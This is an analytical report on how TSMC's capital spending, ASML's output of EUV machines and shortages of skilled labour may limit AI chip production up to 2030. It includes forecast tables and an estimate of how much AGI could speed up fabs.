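Wafer supply in 2030 depends partly on budgets that TSMC will set in 2027 and 2028. Its customers want it to spend more, but TSMC would bear most of the loss if their demand fell short. In January 2026, just after TSMC announced a budget of $52–56 billion, an analyst asked C.C. Wei about fears of an AI bubble. Wei said he was "very nervous" and that careless spending on this scale would be "a big disaster" for TSMC.

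### Why TSMC is cautious

A foundry pays for a fab before earning anything from it, then spreads the cost over later years as depreciation. TSMC depreciates most of its machines over about five years. IBS estimated that a 3nm fab with a capacity of 50,000 wafers a month would cost $20 billion. The machines would make up about $16 billion of that, so their depreciation would be about $3.2 billion a year, however many wafers the fab processed.

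| Utilisation | Machine depreciation per wafer |
|---|---|
| 100% | $5,300 |
| 75% | $7,100 |
| 50% | $10,700 |

At Epoch AI's estimated price of $20,000 for a 3nm wafer, this depreciation equals about a quarter of the price when a fab is full and more than half when it runs at half capacity. A foundry with idle lines may also have to cut its prices.

TSMC went through a mild version of this in 2023, when its shipments fell just after its pandemic expansion. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs, dropped from about 60 percent to 54 percent. Intel fared worse because it built fabs for foundry customers but attracted few of them. In July 2025 its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told staff that Intel had invested too much too soon, and cancelled planned factories in Germany and Poland.

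According to van Gerven (2025), in *The semiconductor industry is showing restraint amid AI boom*, earlier booms and busts also explain why chipmakers were raising capex only modestly in late 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had recently gone to a TSMC sports event to press for more wafers, but got fewer than he wanted.

TSMC now has more room for error than it had in 2023. Its gross margin was 66.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while its long-term target is 56 percent or higher. If revenue fell by a fifth and manufacturing costs didn't fall at all, the margin would still be above the target:

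1 − 0.336 ÷ 0.8 = 58 percent

That cushion could shrink as new fabs open. 謝 (2026) reports in *台積電 2027 年資本支出可能上看 850 億美元* that Bank of America expects depreciation to grow about 20 percent a year from 2026 to 2028. The bank expects revenue to grow faster, but 謝 points out that depreciation will rise even if revenue doesn't.

### The argument of "TSMC Risk"

The technology analyst Ben Thompson accepts that this caution is rational but argues that it has been very expensive for everyone else. Like Chiam and colleagues, Thompson traces the chip shortage to TSMC's low spending in 2023 and 2024, in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, written after the January call. The big cloud companies, by contrast, had sharply increased their spending after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

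Executives at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta had all said that demand for AI computing exceeded their supply. Wei said that cloud companies had named TSMC's silicon as their bottleneck, ahead of electricity. Thompson concludes that these companies have already lost revenue because they had too few chips.

TSMC avoids the risk of idle fabs by building too little, but its customers then risk having too few chips. Their loss is harder to see because forgone revenue doesn't bankrupt anyone, but Thompson thinks it could reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028. In this view, asking TSMC to build more won't help because the company has already declined to take the risk of idle fabs.

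Thompson's proposed remedy is competition. If TSMC feared losing customers to Samsung or Intel, it would invest more, and the rival's fabs would add to the total. But no chip designer wants to be the first to switch. Moving a chip to a new foundry takes years and could produce a worse chip, while the possible saving is small compared with the cost of a whole AI system.

This account fits 2026 better than 2025. Epoch AI estimates that packaging and then high-bandwidth memory limited AI chip production for most of 2025, so more processor wafers alone would have added few finished chips. TSMC's restraint may still have contributed to the packaging shortage, since the same capex budget pays for its packaging lines, but it did not cause the memory shortage.

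Thompson also has the benefit of hindsight. TSMC had idle lines in 2023, and even Dean, who forecast rapid AI growth, thought in 2025 that a wafer shortage before 2028 was very unlikely.

The claim that only competition would change TSMC's behaviour is harder to judge. TSMC raised its 2026 budget by another $8 billion in July, before any rival had taken much of its AI business. Morningstar attributes the increase to cloud companies raising their own budgets for 2027. But according to 张, Wei said in October that TSMC did not want to leave business to others, which is the motive Thompson expects competition to provide.

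In January Wei said that a customer needs two to three years to design a product for a new advanced process and another one to two years to reach high volume. A company that chose Intel in December 2026 would therefore start getting large numbers of chips between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. So rivals are unlikely to add much output this decade, and until they do, competition would increase supply mainly by pressuring TSMC to spend more.

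### How far TSMC has changed pace

In response to critics, TSMC says it plans capacity with its customers and its customers' customers. Before the January budget, Wei spent three to four months talking to cloud companies, and they showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses. He also checked their finances and found that the companies were "very rich", richer than TSMC.

These checks guard against over-ordering, a familiar problem in the chip industry. During a shortage, chip designers may order more than they need in the hope of getting a larger allocation, then cancel the excess. Talking to the companies that will run the chips, and checking that their data centres exist, makes such orders easier to spot but doesn't show whether the cloud companies' own forecasts are right. Wei said he did not know whether the boom could last three to five years, though he expected AI demand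 to grow for many years.

The budget has still grown quickly. Its $62 billion midpoint for 2026 is 61 percent of the company's total spending from 2023 through 2025. Thompson was criticising a planned rise of 32 percent for 2026, which the company increased to 52 percent in July.

In October TSMC repeated that its total capital spending for 2026–2028 would be significantly higher than for the previous three years. 张's article counts nearly 25 construction projects worldwide. In the transcript of the call, Wei mentions nearly 20 factories, with 13 planned in Taiwan and five or six abroad.

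Board approvals suggest that spending will keep rising. TSMC's board approved $40.9 billion in November, bringing the 2026 total to $146.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC’s 2026 Capital Approvals Reach About $146.6 Billion* (2026). These approvals cover several years of construction and deliveries, so they are not a budget for 2027. Bank of America puts the increase over 2025's approvals at 116 percent, 钛媒体 reports, which implies that the board approved about $68 billion in 2025. TSMC's planned spending for the following year, 2026, is $62 billion. If 2027 spending bore the same ratio to 2026 approvals, it would be about $134 billion. No published forecast comes close to that, and one year's ratio is weak evidence, but the approvals show that TSMC has authority to spend more than analysts expect.

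A larger share of approved spending is also going to machines, which add capacity sooner than new buildings do. 謝 reports that buildings and cleanrooms made up 35 percent of approvals in the year to August, down from an average of 47 percent in 2024 and 2025.

TSMC's Arizona plan is a much looser commitment. Since December 2020, Taiwan's government has approved $44 billion of TSMC investment in the United States, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026). That is about a sixth of the $265 billion TSMC has announced for Arizona.

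For 2027, 张 gives the Bloomberg survey average and the Goldman Sachs and UBS forecasts. Citi's forecast comes from 金融界's *花旗预计台积电到2027年营收增幅或保持四成以上* (2026), and Bank of America's comes from 钛媒体.

| Forecast | Published | Capex in 2027 | Increase on $62 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg survey average | October 2026 | $75 billion | 21% |
| Citi | October 2026 | $81 billion | 31% |
| Bank of America | November 2026 | $83 billion | 34% |
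| Goldman Sachs | October 2026 | $85 billion | 37% |
| UBS | October 2026 | $90 billion | 45% |

According to Bank of America, the market consensus rose from $75 billion in August to about $80 billion in November. The bank considers anything from $80 billion to $90 billion possible. Citi expects a much smaller increase in 2028, to $90 billion. Citi's forecasts amount to average growth of about 20 percent a year from 2026, between the 15 and 25 percent paths in the previous section.

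### What TSMC can afford

TSMC's revenue was $122 billion in 2025, and growth of 44 percent would raise it to about $176 billion in 2026. Capital spending would be about 35 percent of that revenue, close to the 33 percent in 2024 and 34 percent in 2025, even though the budget is larger.

The company could spend a larger share of its revenue on capex. Its operations generated cash equal to about 60 percent of revenue in 2025 and 62 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Dividends took 10 to 12 percent, which leaves about half of revenue for capex without borrowing or using savings. The table shows the revenue that three of the previous section's spending paths would require in 2030, first if capex takes half of revenue and then if it stays at 35 percent. Brackets give the annual revenue growth needed from 2026.

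| Capex growth per year | Capex in 2030 | Revenue needed, capex at half | Revenue needed, capex at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $108 billion | $217 billion (5%) | $307 billion (15%) |
| 25% | $151 billion | $303 billion (15%) | $429 billion (25%) |
| 50% | $314 billion | $628 billion (37%) | $889 billion (50%) |

TSMC's guidance of 25 percent average annual revenue growth from 2024 implies revenue of about $274 billion in 2029, and another year at that rate would bring it to $342 billion in 2030. TSMC's capital spending would then take 32 percent of revenue if it grew 15 percent a year, or 44 percent if it grew 25 percent a year. TSMC could pay for either with cash from its own operations.

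On the 50 percent path, spending would reach 92 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2030. Spending from 2027 to 2030 would total $756 billion, while half of the guided revenue is about $528 billion, which leaves a shortfall of $228 billion. TSMC held $126 billion in cash and securities in September 2026, a little over half of that shortfall. If it spent all of this money and paid no dividends for four years, it could just about cover the gap. Few shareholders would agree to this, and TSMC says it wants its dividend to keep rising.

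But the guidance is probably too low. Bank of America forecasts revenue of NT$8.92 trillion in 2028, according to 謝, or about $280 billion at the exchange rate TSMC assumed in October. That is more than the guidance implies for 2029. It is also just enough to support the 50 percent path in 2028, when capex would be $140 billion, or half of revenue. After that, revenue would also have to grow 50 percent a year to keep capex from exceeding that share.

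TSMC seems unlikely to earn that much revenue, because its AI accelerator revenue would have to grow much faster than AI spending. According to van Gerven, UBS estimated in November 2025 that the world's AI capital spending would rise from $423 billion that year to $1.3 trillion in 2030. TSMC's AI accelerator revenue in 2025 was about $22 billion, or roughly 5 percent of that year's spending. Even if TSMC's other revenue doubled to $200 billion by 2030, AI accelerators would have to bring in about $428 billion for the company to reach the $628 billion in the table. That is a third of the AI capital spending UBS expects in 2030.

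The UBS forecast is a year old and may be too low, and TSMC's figure leaves out ordinary processors and network chips for AI data centres. Even so, the 50 percent path requires AI spending several times as high as UBS expected, or a much larger share of that spending for TSMC. The 25 percent path requires neither, because it matches UBS's forecast growth rate for AI spending.

### Money from customers and governments

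Customers could pay for fabs. In the second half of 2021, TSMC collected $6.7 billion from customers in advance, equal to more than a fifth of its capex that year. Prepayments move some of the risk from the foundry to the buyer, although the fab costs the same. Non-cancellable orders also shift risk to the buyer, and Patel says such orders won Nvidia the largest allocation of 3nm wafers.

Covering the $228 billion shortfall on the 50 percent path would take 34 times the prepayments of late 2021. But that is about 6 percent of the $3.9 trillion that companies would spend on AI from 2027 to 2030 if spending rose steadily along UBS's forecast. Cloud companies could therefore get TSMC to build faster without first creating a strong competitor, if they were willing to pay for fabs they might not need. Thompson doesn't consider this option. The payments would have to start soon, because money that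 reaches TSMC after 2028 will buy few additional wafers by 2030.

TSMC is also investing in OpenAI and Anthropic, which are customers of TSMC's own customers. In November it approved up to $500 million for each, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC plans investments in Anthropic, OpenAI*. Together the investments equal less than 2 percent of its 2026 capex budget, so they barely affect what it can spend on fabs, but they give it a small additional stake in the demand it is trying to judge.

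Subsidies probably affect where TSMC builds more than how much it builds. In 2024 the United States awarded the company up to $6.6 billion in grants for Arizona, about 2.5 percent of the investment now planned there. The American tax credit for chip factories is worth more. A 2025 law raised it from 25 to 35 percent of qualifying investment for projects that start construction by the end of 2026, so a $28 billion fab could receive almost $10 billion.

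The Arizona site also depends less on subsidies than it used to. Bank of America estimates that its net profit margin without subsidies was about 38 percent in the second quarter of 2026, 謝 reports, compared with minus 90 percent in 2025. The company's overall net profit margin was about 50 percent.

### Samsung, Intel and Rapidus

TSMC's rivals start from such a small base that even rapid growth would add few wafers by 2030. Epoch AI's central estimate implies a combined output of about 380,000 advanced wafers for them in 2025. If they tripled that output by 2030, they would add 760,000 wafers a year, less than 8 percent of the 10.0 million that TSMC makes in the previous section's 25 percent case.

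Samsung has the most immediate chance to grow, through its Texas plant, but its foundry business does not aim for a turnaround until 2028.

In 2025 Intel raised about $16 billion from the American government, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. If Intel spent all of it on one 2nm fab, it could pay for capacity of about 340,000 wafers a year at IBS's estimated cost. Intel has also gained Tesla as the first large customer for its 14A process, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *TSMC és Elon Musk közös félvezetőgyárat tervez* (2026). Thompson wants chip buyers to make this kind of commitment, though one customer won't fill several fabs.

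Rapidus, a Japanese company that relies heavily on government money, aims to start 2nm production in 2027. It has no record of making chips in volume, and its customers face the same years of design work that Wei described. If it were running a fab at a full capacity of 25,000 wafers a month by 2030, it would add 300,000 wafers a year.

In July TSMC said that its rivals had money and political support, but that technology, manufacturing skill and customers' trust would decide the outcome of the competition, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. TSMC has an interest in saying this, but Intel's experience since 2021 supports the point that spending on fabs does not by itself attract customers.

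### Terafab

Elon Musk's companies are trying another approach, in which chip buyers build the factory. Terafab, a planned chipmaking complex in Texas, would supply Tesla, SpaceX and xAI (Yu, 2026, *Inside Terafab*). Its first phase involves more than $16.8 billion of planned investment and a $30 million state grant (Zhang, 2026, *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk’s Terafab*).

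Terafab is less firm than its headline figure suggests. Zhang reports that SpaceX and Tesla have agreed only on a general framework and have yet to negotiate specific projects, schedules and spending. Intel joined in April and is expected to contribute expertise in chip design, manufacturing and packaging. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Terafab has started ordering machines from ASML and three other toolmakers.

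Terafab has offered TSMC funding, an equity stake and fixed purchase agreements in return for new capacity, according to the same outlet. These terms would remove much of the risk that makes TSMC cautious, because Musk's companies would pay for the fab and promise to buy its output. TSMC confirmed the talks in October.

Musk and TSMC disagree over who would run Terafab. Musk said on 7 October that his companies would build and operate it, and that TSMC might sublease part of it. Eight days later Wei said that various arrangements were possible "but the fab has to be run by TSMC". *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab* (Chen, 2026) describes that condition as non-negotiable. TSMC has also sent teams to Texas to assess sites of its own.

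Terafab's first phase could add at most about 360,000 wafers a year if all $16.8 billion went into 2nm capacity at IBS's estimated cost. The real figure would be lower because the plan also includes memory, packaging and testing on the same site. A fab begun in August 2026 would reach full output between the second half of 2029 and the second half of 2031 on Wei's usual timetable of three to five years.

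If TSMC ran Terafab, it could use a process that already works and staff who know it, so the wafers would probably come sooner. But some of the staff and machines might otherwise have gone to TSMC's own new fabs, and Terafab's output would then partly replace wafers that TSMC was going to make anyway.

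## Limits on lithography machines and skilled labour

A bigger budget adds wafers only if equipment makers can also produce more. When they can't, chipmakers bid up prices or wait longer, and the elasticity of wafer production to capex falls. Suppose chipmakers raise equipment spending by 50 percent in a year, but toolmakers can supply only 30 percent more machines:

ln(1.3) ÷ ln(1.5) ≈ 0.65

The elasticity of machine purchases is then 0.65. The rest of the money raises prices by about 15 percent or goes into deposits for later deliveries. If toolmakers can't increase output at all, the elasticity is zero.

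*GATE* assumes that doubling the pace of expansion multiplies the extra cost of expanding quickly by 16 for AI computing hardware and by four for ordinary capital.

The shortage of EUV machines seems to be lengthening the queue for them more than it raises their price. Patel says ASML has never raised the price of a machine by more than the improvement in its capability. In October 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand. Some customers already wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

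### Patel's ceiling of 200 gigawatts

Power for data centres was the most common limit on AI computing in 2024 and 2025, but chip production is now becoming the tightest limit, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank. Patel expects ASML's output of EUV machines to become the tightest limit by 2028 or 2029.

Patel's calculation starts with the wafers in one gigawatt of Nvidia Rubin systems. Each of the 55,000 3nm wafers passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, once for each layer that needs it:

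55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million exposures

The 5nm and memory wafers add about 900,000 EUV exposures, bringing the total to about 2 million. If a 5nm wafer has 13 EUV layers, the 6,000 5nm wafers need about 80,000 of these exposures. The other 820,000 must come from the 170,000 memory wafers, at about five layers each. Memory therefore accounts for about two-fifths of the EUV exposures needed for a gigawatt of AI chips.

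Patel assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time:

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 exposures a year

2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 machines per gigawatt

Patel rounds this to three and a half. Chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines at the time of the interview in March 2026. Patel expected ASML to make about 70 more in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to a little over 100 a year by 2030. That would put about 700 machines in use by the end of the decade:

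700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 gigawatts a year

The 3.5 EUV machines cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs about $50 billion. Even if the machines doubled in price, the total cost of AI computing would rise by only about 2 percent. AI companies could easily afford that, so high prices alone would do little to reduce their demand for the machines.

### ASML's plans since March

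ASML now plans to expand faster than Patel assumed. It shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to *Chip Manufacturing Constraints as a Structural Barrier to Orbital Compute*, an unsigned research page that cites analysts' figures. In July, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at about 65 standard EUV machines. It planned to add 30 percent for 2027 and was looking into another 30 percent for 2028, which would raise capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

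By October ASML was looking for ways to exceed the 2028 figure. JPMorgan analysts who met its finance chief reported that it was studying how to make more than 110 machines in 2028, according to Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates*. If it succeeded, ASML would reach Patel's figure for 2030 about two years early.

The table compares the two paths, starting from 275 machines at the beginning of 2026. Patel gives no figures for 2028 and 2029, so the table uses a steady rise for those years. It keeps ASML's output at 110 after 2028, which may be too low because ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September.

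| Year | New machines, Patel | Total, Patel | New machines, ASML's plans | Total, ASML's plans | Growth in total, ASML's plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 70 | 345 | 65 | 340 | 24% |
| 2027 | 80 | 425 | 85 | 425 | 25% |
| 2028 | 87 | 512 | 110 | 535 | 26% |
| 2029 | 93 | 605 | 110 | 645 | 21% |
| 2030 | 100 | 705 | 110 | 755 | 17% |

With 755 machines, the ceiling rises from 200 to about 216 gigawatts a year. But a machine that ASML ships in 2030 will add little to that year's chip production. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer, and then rebuilds and tests it there, which takes many months. If we count only the 645 machines shipped by the end of 2029, the ceiling for 2030 is about 184 gigawatts.

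The assumed speed of 75 wafers an hour is harder to check, but it fits TSMC's production reasonably well. The earlier estimates for TSMC in 2026 were 2.37 million 3nm and 2nm wafers and 2.15 million 5nm wafers. At 20 EUV layers for each 3nm or 2nm wafer and 13 for each 5nm wafer, this production requires about 75 million exposures, or about 127 machines. That is a little under half of the 275 machines that existed at the start of the year, leaving the others for Samsung, Intel and the memory makers.

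The same method suggests that the supply of EUV machines won't stop TSMC from following the 25 percent spending path to 2030. TSMC would need about 313 machines to make the 10.0 million advanced wafers on that path, 186 more than in 2026. The additional machines are about half of the 370 that ASML would ship from 2026 through 2029, so TSMC would need only a slightly larger share than it seems to have now.

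Faster growth after 2030 would be much harder. To increase the world's stock of EUV machines by 40 percent in 2030, ASML would have to ship about 258 that year, more than twice its planned output for 2028. Without those machines, or large gains in machine speed, wafer production would not grow by 40 percent even if spending grew as fast as the stock model requires.

### Machines for phones and memory

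The 200-gigawatt ceiling assumes that every EUV machine is used for AI chips or their memory. Patel notes that some will still be used for phones, PCs and other products. The next table shows the yearly ceiling in gigawatts if other products use 275 machines (the world total at the start of 2026) or half of all machines.

| Machines counted | All work for AI | Others keep 275 | Others keep half |
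|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, 700 by the end of 2030 | 200 | 121 | 100 |
| ASML's plans, 755 by the end of 2030 | 216 | 137 | 108 |
| ASML's plans, 645 by the end of 2029 | 184 | 106 | 92 |

Keeping 275 machines is generous, because AI chips already used some of them. Even so, the 2030 result is about 106 gigawatts, about twice the 52 gigawatts a year that Sam Altman has discussed for OpenAI.

The faster compute forecasts exceed this ceiling. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that installed computing capacity will grow 2.3x a year. If computing speed per watt improves 1.28x a year, power use must grow about 1.8x a year. Starting from 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026, the industry would have to add about 250 gigawatts in 2030, more than any figure in the table. Europe 2031's forecast, which already allows for scarce EUV machines, adds only about 73 gigawatts in its last year.

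These comparisons all use Rubin's ratio of machines to gigawatts. If the EUV work needed per gigawatt falls by 5 percent a year, in line with the long-run trend in wafers per gigawatt, the ceilings for 2030 rise by about a fifth. Even then, meeting the forecast in *AI in 2030* would require using almost every machine for AI.

A limit on the industry's total output doesn't apply in the same way to the largest AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that, if investment continues, chip production is unlikely to stop those models from scaling at current rates before 2030, because one company can take a larger share of the world's chips. It cites an estimate that a single company might own 10 to 40 percent of them.

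### Why EUV output rises slowly

An EUV machine has four main parts, each with its own supply chain. Cymer, an ASML company in San Diego, makes the light source. The source fires a laser three times at each droplet in a stream of tin, and the heated tin emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The German company Zeiss makes the optics, curved mirrors that focus the light. Patel estimates that each machine needs about 18 of these mirrors, each with many extremely thin coatings. A small flaw in a coating or in the curve can ruin the image.

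The other two parts are moving stages, one holding the mask and the other the wafer, which accelerate in opposite directions at about nine times the force of gravity. Successive layers on the wafer have to line up to within about 3 nanometres, so each part of the machine needs to be even more accurate than that.

Zeiss needs to make only about 1,100 mirrors a year to supply 60 machines. This is closer to craft work than to mass production, and Patel thinks fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do it. ASML's supply chain has over ten thousand suppliers, many of them several steps removed from ASML. To double its output, ASML needs all the critical suppliers to expand, and it can't quickly train new people for the most specialised work.

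Many suppliers also doubt that they will need so much capacity. Patel says Nvidia plans for somewhat fewer chips than AI companies ask for, and companies further up the supply chain plan for fewer again, in some cases only half. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* describes the same problem among makers of data-centre equipment. Their factories need decades of demand to pay off, and some remember the early 2000s, when gas-turbine makers expanded for a boom in electricity demand that didn't last.

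ASML's plans suggest that this caution is fading. Growth from 48 machines in 2025 to 110 in 2028 would average 32 percent a year. Patel said in March that ASML would make only a little over 100 a year by 2030 even if it expanded very aggressively. His estimate therefore depended on what ASML and its suppliers were willing to build as well as what was technically possible. But orders placed in 2028 or later would come too late to change the 2030 ceiling much.

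### Ways to print more wafers

Making existing machines faster is probably the quickest way to raise the ceiling. Patel's calculation deliberately leaves out such gains. ASML is working to raise the power of its light source from 500 to 1,000 watts, but this won't double output, because the machine also spends time moving and aligning wafers. ASML (2026) said in April that it would meet demand with both new machines and upgrades to those already in fabs. If upgrades and faster new models raised average speed by 5 percent a year from 2026 to 2030, the ceiling would rise by about 22 percent.

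Chipmakers can also save EUV time by simplifying the process, as TSMC did when it cut its 3nm process from about 25 EUV layers to 19. Removing one layer from a 20-layer process saves 55,000 exposures per gigawatt, a little under 3 percent of the total. If a newer node instead needed 25 layers, and everything else stayed the same, a gigawatt would take 14 percent more exposures and the 200-gigawatt ceiling would fall to about 176.

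Chipmakers can replace some EUV layers with multiple patterning on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light of a longer wavelength. This technique builds one fine pattern from several coarser ones, and Chinese chipmakers already use it to make 7nm chips. But the extra passes need more etching and deposition equipment and create more chances for defects. ASML has capacity for about 130 of its most advanced DUV machines in 2026, and that capacity is due to grow by 30 percent in 2027, no faster than its EUV capacity.

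High-NA EUV machines could reduce the need for multiple patterning. NA, or numerical aperture, measures the range of angles from which the optics collect light. Machines with a higher NA print finer details, so one exposure can do work that would otherwise take two or more. ASML's figure of 65 machines for 2026 covers only the standard, low-NA type, so High-NA machines would be in addition to those 65.

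张 reports that TSMC doesn't plan to use High-NA machines until 2030, when C.C. Wei expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for volume production. TSMC plans to introduce larger, 12-inch masks in 2031. Wei rejected an analyst's suggestion that adopting High-NA later than competitors would put TSMC at a disadvantage. On this schedule, High-NA will add few wafers at TSMC by 2030.

Going back to 7nm would save EUV time, but the chips would perform much worse, as described earlier. Chip designers could put several 7nm dies in one package to avoid some of the slow links between chips, as Huawei has done with its Ascend chips. But Patel points out that the same packaging also works for 3nm chips, so they would keep their performance advantage.

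A second EUV supplier is unlikely to help much this decade. Patel expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030, but not to make many of them. ASML had machines working in the early 2010s and needed another five to seven years to get them into mass production.

### Skilled labour

The supply of trained people may become a tighter limit as expansion plans grow. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues, as Epoch AI does, that the wait for chips grows with the size of the order. TSMC would need three to five years to build fabs for an order of 10 million chips. For a billion chips, the world would first have to train more engineers and technicians and build more of everything upstream, including the "tools to build the tools".

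The estimate for 10 million chips proved too pessimistic for the industry as a whole. By Dean's projection, the industry made the equivalent of 9 million H100-sized chips in 2025, only two years after the paper appeared, because AI chips took a growing share of existing fabs' wafers. Now that this share has less room to rise, the longer waits the paper estimated are more relevant.

Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt (2025) conclude in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that shortages of skilled labour make it unlikely that added manufacturing capacity alone will bring cumulative computing capacity above 10³⁶ FLOP by 2034. They think this makes some near-term scenarios for transformative AI less likely, but they still consider a large expansion from current production plausible.

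That limit of 10³⁶ operations is far above the forecasts considered so far. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3×10²² a year. If the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.3x a year from Dean's estimate of 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025, it would reach about 35 billion by the end of 2034. Running nonstop, those chips would have done about 1.3×10³³ operations in total by then, less than one seven-hundredth of the limit. Reaching the limit would take growth of about 4.8x a year. The finding counts against an extreme expansion, but it doesn't show that a lack of skilled people will hold back the growth that Epoch AI or Dean projects.

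Labour shortages could still delay particular fabs well before then. Manufacturing Today's *The US chip boom has a 157,000-worker problem* warns that a shortfall of 157,000 workers could slow the ramp-up of American factories. These factories need operators and maintenance technicians, as well as process engineers and equipment specialists with years of training. The risk to TSMC's total output is smaller, because most of the factories it plans for the next few years are in Taiwan.

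Technicians are probably easier to find than specialist engineers. In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an engineer at a Samsung fab in the United States notes that short courses can prepare entry-level workers in 8 to 10 weeks. A full technician qualification takes about two years. The engineer accepts a McKinsey estimate that the country will be short of 90,000 skilled technicians but expects more money for training to help. Even with more money, experienced optics and process engineers take much longer to train.

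### Whether AI could speed up chip manufacturing

In the same post, the engineer, who builds AI systems for fabs, estimates how much artificial general intelligence (AGI) could raise chip output if it could suddenly do all digital white-collar work at ten times human speed. In the first two to three years, annual growth in advanced chip capacity would rise from the 14 percent in SEMI's forecast to between 16.8 and 18.2 percent, and growth in total capacity would rise from 7 percent to between 8.4 and 9.1 percent. After three years, advanced capacity would be only about 8 to 11 percent larger than without AGI.

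The estimate assumes that AI speeds up planning, design and analysis but not most physical work. The engineer puts fab construction at 18 to 38 months, depending on the country, and thinks AGI would save three to six months through better scheduling. Assembling an EUV machine takes four to five months, or seven to nine including installation. Getting a leading-edge process to good yields has usually taken one to two years, because engineers have to repeatedly run wafers, find the defects and adjust the process, and a single run can take months.

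Simulation can't yet replace those runs. A change at one step can cause a defect hundreds of steps later, and some faults appear only when a fab processes large numbers of wafers. The engineer also expects humanoid robots to help little, even if they were available immediately, because advanced fabs already automate almost everything except maintenance and repair.

The engineer is 70 to 80 percent confident in this account of the bottlenecks but much less sure what AGI could do. The post calls the 20 to 30 percent increase in growth rates "ultimately a guess". It doesn't calculate the increase from the separate delays, so a reader who accepts all the delays could still arrive at a different figure. In places it also gives ASML's yearly output of 65 EUV machines as a quarterly figure.

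The 14 percent baseline is also out of date. If the stock model's growth of 21 to 25 percent a year increased by the same proportion, it would be 25 to 33 percent. Most of that range is above the expected growth in the number of EUV machines, so AI would also have to make the machines faster or reduce the number of EUV layers.

A more serious objection is that the estimate leaves out how AGI would affect spending. If AI could do all white-collar work, each chip would be worth far more, and companies could pay suppliers to build factories that look too risky today. The engineer would change their mind if AI helped ASML raise output from about 65 to more than 200 EUV machines a year within two years. ASML already hopes to reach 110 in that time without such help. Reaching 200 would still require Zeiss and many smaller suppliers to expand by about 75 percent a year.

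In *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline*, Negele examines another delay, the time between completing a new chip's design and mass-producing it on an existing node. He concludes that companies could probably shorten this delay by spending more than now makes economic sense. Better chips would then reach data centres sooner, but the fabs would process no more wafers.

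AI could also raise computing output by improving yields, which wafer counts don't include. The engineer lists this among the areas where AGI would help most. If better defect analysis raised the share of working dies from 70 to 85 percent, each wafer would produce 21 percent more working dies. That is more than the 8 to 11 percent gain in wafer capacity, and it would require no new EUV machines. But this gain can happen only once, and it would be smaller on mature nodes where yields are already high.
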